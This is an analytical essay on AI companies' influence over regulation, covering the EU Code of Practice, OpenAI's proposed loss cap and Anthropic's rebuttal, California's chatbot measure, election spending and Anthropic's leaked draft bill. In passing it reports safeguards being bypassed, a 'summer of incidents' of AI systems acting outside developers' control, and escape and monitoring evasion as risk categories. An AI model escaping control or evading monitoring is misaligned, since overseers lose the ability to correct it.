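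General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under a separate part of the Act. Their makers have had binding duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Code of Practice is voluntary guidance on how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

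Independent experts, many of them academics, chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that the model makers also got workshops with the chairs that nobody else could attend, and predicted that the companies would do most of the work. The workshops did give the companies an advantage, but a company that wanted a sentence changed still had to persuade a chair who didn't work for it, which no company in the Frontier Model Forum has to do. Two of the chairs, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Nuria Oliver, defended the first draft as a way to make mostly non-European companies follow some basic rules.

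The treatment of discrimination changed a good deal between drafts:

| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a secondary list of risks for companies to consider |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Not among the four risks every signatory to the safety chapter must assess, but companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks |

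The four risks that remained were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This weakening suited the companies because a shorter list means less work for them. The final text only partly reversed it.

A reasonable argument for the change is that the Act ties "systemic risk" to what the most capable models can do, while a small, simple model can discriminate against job applicants as well as a large one can. The chairs may have found this argument convincing regardless of who made it. To show that the companies caused the change, a critic would need the notes from the private workshops and evidence that the chairs had meant to keep discrimination on the main list.

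The Code also requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with two exceptions. A company can skip the evaluation if the model is no more dangerous than a similar one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The second exception is sensible in a field with few evaluators, but it also gives companies less reason to help the field grow.

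### The American centre and the companies' forum

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of a Commerce Department agency that has written measurement standards for more than a century. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. More than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined a consortium to advise it. It was set up without power to license a model or stop its release.

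In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and adjusted its job. It still tests models for national security risks and develops voluntary standards, but it is now also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Like the old Minerals Management Service, the centre has both a safety task and an interest in the industry's success. The government chose this arrangement openly, so it isn't evidence that companies captured the centre.

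The department above it can act more forcefully. In 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, access to its Fable 5 model, after a report that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic disputed the report but disabled access worldwide. Rudaw reports that the department lifted the order on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards and worked with federal agencies. The episode suggests that the American government doesn't simply do what AI companies want. It also shows that officials can impose heavy restrictions without a published standard that outsiders could use to judge the decision.

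The Frontier Model Forum is the simplest case. Four companies founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes papers on topics such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Campaign groups and governments have no vote, which is normal for an industry association, and the Forum openly presents itself as one.

The Forum's papers may still gain some legal weight. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish how they take account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the Forum's members agreed that two days of testing by ten biologists was enough, a company could cite that agreement in its published plan, even though no public body had considered whether it was. API's voluntary standard for offshore drilling had a similar status before regulators made it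 compulsory. So far this is only a possibility, and a regulator could prevent it by writing its own standard first.

### Perplexity and its rivals

In November 2026 AI companies began to argue publicly about how to measure what a future limit would restrict. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure called perplexity. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers could use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

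Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A developer trains a model on a vast amount of writing and code, a stage called pretraining, and then tests it on text that was not in the training data, one word fragment at a time. If the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct fragments is one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If the mean is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

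OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). With natural logarithms, this is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, so small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

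Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, followed on 30 November with a broader call for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, summarised in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The Rupture Brief notes that neither essay names an outside body to check compliance. OpenAI had earlier favoured an international body with the power to slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

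Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own losses, but gives three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which the Japanese news site oaoage describes in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Developers can change the loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. And companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

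oaoage gives some of Kaplan's figures, which compare the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable by this index. A rule against index scores above 145 would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Kaplan's main objection therefore seems right to us, at least for a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki wanted to use other measurements too.

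A company under a limit would also want to game the test by making its model look worse at prediction than it was. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code. A company using a similar test could leave some code out of pretraining to keep its loss above the limit, then teach the model to program later. Cigarette makers had a similar opportunity because the testing machine left the filter holes uncovered.

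### Who would gain from each measure

A cap on loss would leave a company free to keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, where OpenAI has been very successful. But the cap would also restrict pretraining, where OpenAI's progress has recently been fastest, and by publishing its figures the company showed competitors how much progress it had made. Pachocki acknowledges this disadvantage, which is evidence against the view that OpenAI simply picked the measure that suited it.

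Anthropic has interests here too. An unreleased model it has from November has a much lower loss than its earlier ones, so a cap could soon affect its own plans. Anthropic also largely controls the index Kaplan prefers to loss for some purposes. Epoch AI created the original version from public test results. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the group, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's. Companies can game an index as well, and Epoch AI warns that developers can train for its tests.

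Existing laws mostly use a third measure, the amount of computing used in training. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This favours developers who need less computing to build capable models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), on the Chinese site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If he counts operations the way the law does, some of the most capable models in the world fall below the threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing as a measure for roughly this reason.

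| Measure | What it misses | Who would probably gain |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Gains from reinforcement learning | Companies strong in reinforcement learning |
| Capability index | Abilities the chosen tests don't cover | Whoever chooses the tests |
| Computing | Gains in efficiency | Companies with efficient training methods |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the companies' results. An outside body could fix this by keeping a secret collection of text and code and testing every company's models on it. It would have to calculate loss per character, because models divide text into fragments differently. Kaplan supports a role for outside evaluators and wants to combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

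No government has adopted a limit based on these proposals, so none of this amounts to capture. The companies are also disagreeing in public, whereas Philip Morris and British American Tobacco settled their dispute over the Barclay cigarette inside their own research organisation. The danger would come if the companies agreed on a measure among themselves and regulators accepted it because they had no alternative.

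### Staff who move between companies and institutes

Government institutes need people who have worked on frontier models, and few people outside the companies have. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and founded the research group that METR grew out of. Geoffrey Irving, the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI.

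Moves from government to AI companies deserve more attention. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in early 2025 and soon joined Anthropic to work on socially useful applications of its models. Months earlier, her institute had signed a testing agreement with Anthropic and evaluated one of its models. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

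Kelly's move is close to the worrying kind, in which an official joins a company whose product she recently judged. But there is no sign that the institute went easy on Anthropic. In November 2024, it and the British institute reported that testers had got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, an awkward finding for a company that markets itself on safety.

We can learn little either way from one career, and nobody appears to have published a count of where AI institutes' staff go next, as Bien and Prasad did for FDA drug reviewers. A comparison like the one of patent examiners would be a better test, but it may not be possible for years because there are so few institutes and published evaluations. In the meantime, the institutes could publish where their senior staff go and how long they must wait before working on matters they handled in government.

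### The United Nations panel

Governments also rely on official summaries of the science. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It is allowed to describe the scientific consensus but not to prescribe policy, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. In its preliminary report, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July, the panel warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. A full report is due in 2027.

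In September the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation into the panel's ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The UN then acknowledged conflicts of interest, according to Ahmed (2026) in *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

Outsiders can trace at least one tie of this kind. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. LawZero's early backers included Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, and both Tallinn and Eric Schmidt were early investors in Anthropic. The tie is indirect, and Bengio has for years called for stricter control of AI companies, so it would be odd to read his warnings as a favour to their investors. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated might worry that he is biased towards overstating them, since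 LawZero's work matters more if the dangers are serious.

The rules for handling such ties seem to be the larger problem. Members are unpaid and serve as individuals, and the founding resolution calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest. But governments couldn't agree on detailed procedures and left them open, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, a plenary of governments sets the conflict-of-interest policy for the UN's climate panel. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the report for naming its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or explaining how the panel manages their influence.

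The panel also depends on companies for facts. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* complains that the section on dangerous cyber abilities took its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model from two Anthropic pages and a post by a partner in the company's security programme. The panel may have had few alternatives, because Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations, but those claims are still best read as the company's account. This seems a more practical weakness than the panel's donors, and fairly easy to fix, for instance by marking which findings someone outside the company has reproduced.

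A separate UN project, the AI for Good Global Commission, has much closer corporate ties than the scientific panel. Common Dreams reports that the UN and its telecoms agency convened the commission, that Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs it, and that Amazon's chief executive is a member. The commission's membership is public.

### The standards warning signs in AI

| Warning sign | In AI | Main reason |
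|---|---|---|
| Products do much better on the official test than in realistic use | Unknown | No law yet sets a pass mark for a frontier model |
| A product meets a new limit after the test changes, although the product stays the same | Absent so far | No limit on capability is in force, though the dispute over loss shows how it could happen |
| An industry body supplies the draft and data, and the committee changes little | Partly present | JTC 21 started from texts that company employees had edited, but it rewrote the one on quality management |
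| The organisation that writes the standard also lobbies against safety rules | Partly present | At least two JTC 21 experts also work for a technology lobby group, and the American centre has a mandate to resist foreign rules |
| The law names one method and gives the regulator no quick way to replace it | Partly present | California's legislature would have to change its computing threshold, while the European Commission can adjust the EU's |
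| Few people outside the industry attend, vote or run the tests | Present | Civil society made up 9 per cent of the known members of JTC 21, and its EU-funded groups have no vote. The Code's independent chairs are an exception |

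## AI companies, campaign groups and lawmakers

Campaign groups have few seats on the committees that write AI standards, but they have more ways to influence laws. They can draft bills, publicise harms and, in California, collect signatures to put a proposed law to the voters. A company facing such a group can fight it, join it or pay for a new one, and OpenAI did all three in California within about a year.

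### The California chatbot measure

Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit best known for advising parents on films, games and apps. In 2025 it co-sponsored a California bill, AB 1064, on companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or romantic partner. The bill would have barred companies from offering these chatbots to children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause other harms. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

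Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying it was so broad that it might in effect ban children from using such tools. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* blamed the veto on the companies. They had lobbied, but the governor's worry was reasonable, and he signed a milder chatbot bill the same month.

Common Sense's founder, Jim Steyer, then proposed a ballot measure to bring back much of what the veto had stopped. It would have required the state to sort AI products by risk and identify those that were "unacceptable" for children, according to a news story on ArcaMax. OpenAI responded with its own measure, which largely reflected existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Under both measures, if voters approved both, only the one with more yes votes would take effect, so Common Sense's stricter measure could have failed even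 with majority support.

On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint text. The Act would have required chatbot companies to:

- estimate users' ages and give parents controls
- stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent on them
- stop targeting advertising at children
- pay for independent safety audits, with the state attorney general enforcing the rules

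This went further than OpenAI's first measure, but the provisions Common Sense announced did not include the state list of unacceptable products. Some of the duties would also have required little new work from OpenAI, which had introduced parental controls in September 2025 and was already building a system to estimate users' ages. The audits and enforcement were probably the larger concessions.

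OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the industry's "societal license to be able to operate". Philip Morris wanted similar credibility from moderate health groups in Project Sunrise. But Lehane stated his aim openly, and OpenAI's wish for credibility doesn't show that Common Sense gave anything up. Jim Steyer of Common Sense said he would use whatever route got child safety rules into law.

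State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the chatbot bill that Newsom signed, objected to putting the new rules in the state constitution, where they would be hard to revise. One critic told LAist that any change would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, and that this requirement could block stronger rules as the technology developed. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and other campaigners asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They argued that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue.

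The point about lawsuits matters most. At least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of teenagers who had used ChatGPT, so the company had an obvious interest in limiting lawsuits. Philip Morris made a similar demand in the tobacco talks but eventually dropped it.

### Who paid for the coalition

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition campaigned for the joint measure and asked child safety groups to support it. The San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI provided all of the coalition's funding, although the coalition's outreach messages and website did not mention the company. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that several groups gave their support without knowing about OpenAI's involvement. One nonprofit leader said the episode left "a very grimy feeling".

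OpenAI's support for the measure had been public since January, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that the company had pledged $10 million to it, so a careful reader could have guessed who was paying. But the coalition asked other groups to lend their names without telling them who was paying, which makes it very close to a front group. The hidden funding seems well established, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed anyone's opinion, since the groups had agreed to support the measure based on its content.

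Gizmodo also points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heads another company that sells age verification. This seems a weaker explanation than the lawsuits, because OpenAI had much more at stake in how the law treated ChatGPT.

The campaign seems to have moved from the ballot to the legislature by spring. Common Sense had said in January that it would use either route, and Gizmodo described the Act as proposed legislation. In May Bruce Reed, who runs Common Sense's AI work, said California had a good chance of passing strong chatbot rules that year.

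The partnership looks like a plausible but unproven case of co-optation. OpenAI avoided an expensive public fight with a group that parents trust, and Common Sense got the company's backing for more than OpenAI had first offered. To prove co-optation, a critic would need to show that Common Sense dropped a demand it could have won or became less critical of OpenAI's products.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

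The second of these is becoming easier to check because Common Sense also rates AI products. On 5 May 2026 it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to test them and publish the results, much as crash-test organisations do for cars. The institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the social media company Pinterest, several financiers and the Walton Family Foundation (Common Sense Media, 2026). Its annual budget is $20 million, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026).

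On its website, Common Sense Media acknowledges that some of the institute's funders make products it tests, and says that it alone controls its standards, research and published results. Its advisory board excludes current employees and affiliates of funders, but the rule doesn't mention former employees.

Hendrix lists ratings that Common Sense had published by the time the institute opened:

| Product | Risk rating | Does its maker fund the institute? |
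|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | High | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation |
| Claude | Moderate | Yes, Anthropic does |
| Google Gemini for schools | High | Not on the published list |
| Grok | Unacceptable | Not on the published list |

Common Sense had worked with OpenAI on guidance for families since 2024 and still rated ChatGPT "high risk", which is some evidence of independence. The funders' products did somewhat better than the other two, but four ratings are far too few to tell whether money or the products explain the difference. Common Sense also issued these ratings before the institute existed. A better test would compare the institute's future ratings with those of a group that takes no industry money.

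Reed told Hendrix that the AI companies funding the Youth AI Safety Institute have no say in its tests or in what it publishes, and that it would be "great if government did this". Philanthropic donors might protect the institute from an angry sponsor, as government money protected the Health Effects Institute. But the new institute hasn't published how much each funder gives, so outsiders can't tell how well it would cope if the AI companies stopped funding it.

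### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

By contrast, in 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported that October. The company was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional business.

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. According to him, OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Encode was supporting and OpenAI was trying to weaken. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, said the company had asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, including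 journalists and congressional offices.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. He said the company had reason to ask who was funding groups that opposed it at the same time as Musk, and whether they were working with him. Encode said Musk had not funded the group.

Kwon's explanation accounts reasonably well for the questions about Musk's money, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed a list of journalists or messages about a state bill. Lawyers do often ask for more than they expect to get. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

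The subpoenas came months before the agreement with Common Sense, and no published document shows that the two were parts of one plan. A critic could still see in them Duchin's advice to work with the realists and isolate the radicals. The subpoenas did not silence Encode, and Calvin went on to criticise Anthropic too, in the dispute over its draft bill.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, their executives and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC that Lehane had helped to found, announced that it had more than $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted one national policy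 on AI to replace what it called a patchwork of state laws.

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safety rules. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe how things stood in mid-October, less than three weeks before the elections:

| Group | Position | Money |
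|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Against most state AI laws | $28.4 million spent, more than $20 million left, no new donations to the main group last quarter |
| Public First | For AI safety rules | Another $3 million to a group backing Scott Wiener |
| Tomorrow Together | For AI safety rules | $4 million of spending announced |
| Guardrails Alliance | For AI safety rules | $1.65 million in new donations, $1.2 million spent against candidates whom Leading the Future supported |

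Leading the Future's spending and remaining cash total about half the sum it announced, so some of that money probably never arrived. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff objected, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving.

The group's largest campaign was against Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored the state's main AI safety law and was running for Congress. It spent $8.2 million opposing him, about 29 per cent of its total, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

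Hashim and Irwin think a summer of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control made voters want regulation, and that no amount of money could overcome this. They publish in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so they are not neutral between the two sides. But their election figures come largely from official filings, and the figures make it hard to argue that Leading the Future bought the policy it wanted.

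Anthropic's money deserves the same suspicion as Brockman's. The donation probably didn't change Wiener's mind, because he wrote SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and supported strict AI rules long before Public First existed. But it could still help put a politician who agreed with Anthropic on one bill in a position to vote on the next, much as a company's donations can help charities that already agree with it comment on a rule.

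### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has long presented itself as the AI company that wants strong regulation. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

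Suppose officials learned that a model was about to help criminals shut down hospital computers, and expected 40 deaths, no other serious injuries and $800 million in damage. The bill would not let them block the model. If they expected 60 deaths, they could ask a federal court for an order but could not issue one themselves.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the main differences:

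| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards | Certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Easier | The Commerce Department must persuade a court, which gives no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides many of them | Overrides many of them, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks |
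| Company security, loss of containment and automated AI research | Weaker | Stronger |

Anthropic's draft bill would have let AI companies pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and would have required evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. An evaluator could follow the payment rule and still know that a company might hire a more lenient one next year. The draft gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators later, so only Congress could have fixed this problem.

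Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving it available. The imbalance is real but perhaps smaller than it sounds, because the department would be in court only to argue that a catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces his answers:

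- Congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted.
- The damage thresholds came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.
- The power to stop a model needs a safeguard against abuse, but the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses it.
- Anthropic would rewrite the clause on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

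Cimino's worry about abuse had some basis, because the Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily without publishing any standard. Mowshowitz instead concluded from the same episode that officials should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, under a formal procedure rather than an improvised one. That seems right for a model that could do irreversible harm within days, provided the company gets a quick hearing.

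The clause on state laws is harder to defend. Cimino wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had said Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. A bill with self-certified evaluators doesn't seem to meet that condition. The company may have been aiming for a bill that could pass, since some members of Congress won't vote for AI rules unless the bill limits the states. Even so, Obernolte and Trahan had combined limits on the states with stricter rules for evaluators.

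Opinion was also changing quickly. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated their own draft, which would pre-empt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By October, safety advocates were saying that Anthropic had fallen short of the standard set by the resulting bill.

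AI companies also wanted an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Without one, companies that agreed to slow down AI development for safety reasons could face prosecution or lawsuits. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. An exemption could help a few large companies divide up a market, but it could also allow some useful agreements to slow down that might otherwise be illegal. Its merits depend largely on whether a government body would have to approve each agreement and could cancel it.

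### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse AI companies of trying to avoid regulation, and also of seeking regulation that only they can afford to comply with. Carpenter and Moss treat these as two separate kinds of capture.

The evidence for the first accusation includes the lobbying against AB 1064, Leading the Future's campaign and the weak clauses in Anthropic's draft. The companies usually reply that they want one national law instead of fifty state laws, particularly for the sake of start-ups. But Hashim and Irwin say that Leading the Future had supported overriding state laws without an equivalent national law, and that this position had become untenable by October.

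Much of the second accusation comes from the political right. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the conservative columnist Carney (2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big companies originated the regulations. Critics on the left make a related complaint. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) accuses Anthropic of trying to write its own laws.

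Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the company had supported exempting smaller developers, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. The heavier duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If complying cost $5 million a year, the smallest company covered would pay at most 1 per cent of its revenue, and most start-ups would pay nothing. That is a much lower barrier than the 2009 tobacco law set for new cigarettes, but a company with a hundred times the revenue would pay only about 0.01 per cent.

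The leaked draft fits the first accusation better than the second. A company that wanted to keep rivals out would have reason to ask for strict, expensive licensing, as Philip Morris did when it accepted FDA review of new products. Anthropic instead proposed evaluators who certify themselves, which would also be cheap for its rivals. The limits on blocking a model would protect all frontier developers. Both accusations could still be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times. An antitrust exemption would strengthen the second.

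Regulators are still acting against the companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used companion chatbots. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. According to Axios, the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

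These cases are evidence against the idea that the companies control American regulators in general. They are weaker evidence about any particular law, because one agency can investigate a company while the company helps write another agency's rules. Investigations can also be politically motivated, and the FTC's investigations have not yet led to any penalty.

### Four studies of AI companies' influence

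Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies could capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to missing or weak rules, or to rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Interviews like these can reveal methods that leave no public record and help other researchers decide where to look. But they can't show how often companies succeed, since the experts may all have heard about the same few episodes.

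In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture, drawn from earlier research and news reports. They found 249 cases of these patterns in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common were arguments that regulation is unnecessary or harmful, such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or disputed interpretations of existing laws.

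The 249 cases show that the methods are varied and that journalists often report them, but not all of them are captured decisions. A company that publicly complains about red tape is engaging in ordinary political persuasion, unless something else is wrong. Breaking copyright law is not capture either. News articles also over-represent conflict, so the count can't be used to estimate how common these patterns are in policymaking generally.

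The largest study has the most surprising result. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US agencies. They wanted to know whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, as Wagner's theory of information capture would suggest. They used an AI model to pick out the sources that each comment cited, and then compared comments of the same length. Their estimates imply these averages for a comment of typical length:

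| Who commented | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than most others to cite their own work, although a larger share of the company research they cited had not yet been peer reviewed. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture AI regulation through public comments alone. They also find it odd that companies call for "evidence-based policymaking" but supply so little evidence.

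The study is good evidence about what companies put on the public record, but Wagner's theory concerns the total amount of material as well as its density. Businesses sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group, and the study compared comments of equal length, which removes any advantage from writing longer ones. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to comments, which may contain some of the most technical material. They classified groups by type, not by funder, so a charity that a company had paid to comment would count as civil society. Bertrand and colleagues' work on corporate donations suggests this could matter. The study also doesn't cover private meetings, where the bank regulators Kwak describes heard mostly from large institutions.

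In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. For example, a company could tell lawmakers that its own tests already deal with a danger and that a legal requirement would only slow the company down. The paper is an argument supported by examples. It can help readers notice this political use of safety research, which the other three studies would mostly miss, but it can't show that a company did the research for that purpose. The same test may both protect the public and help the company avoid a law.

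None of the four studies traces a company's request through successive drafts to a changed rule. The leak of Anthropic's bill makes this unusually easy, because researchers can compare the company's wording from before any negotiation with each new version of the FRONTIER Act. Journalists made the same kind of comparison when they found that the Florida NAACP's comments matched a utility's text. Researchers would still have to judge whether any borrowed clause made the law worse.
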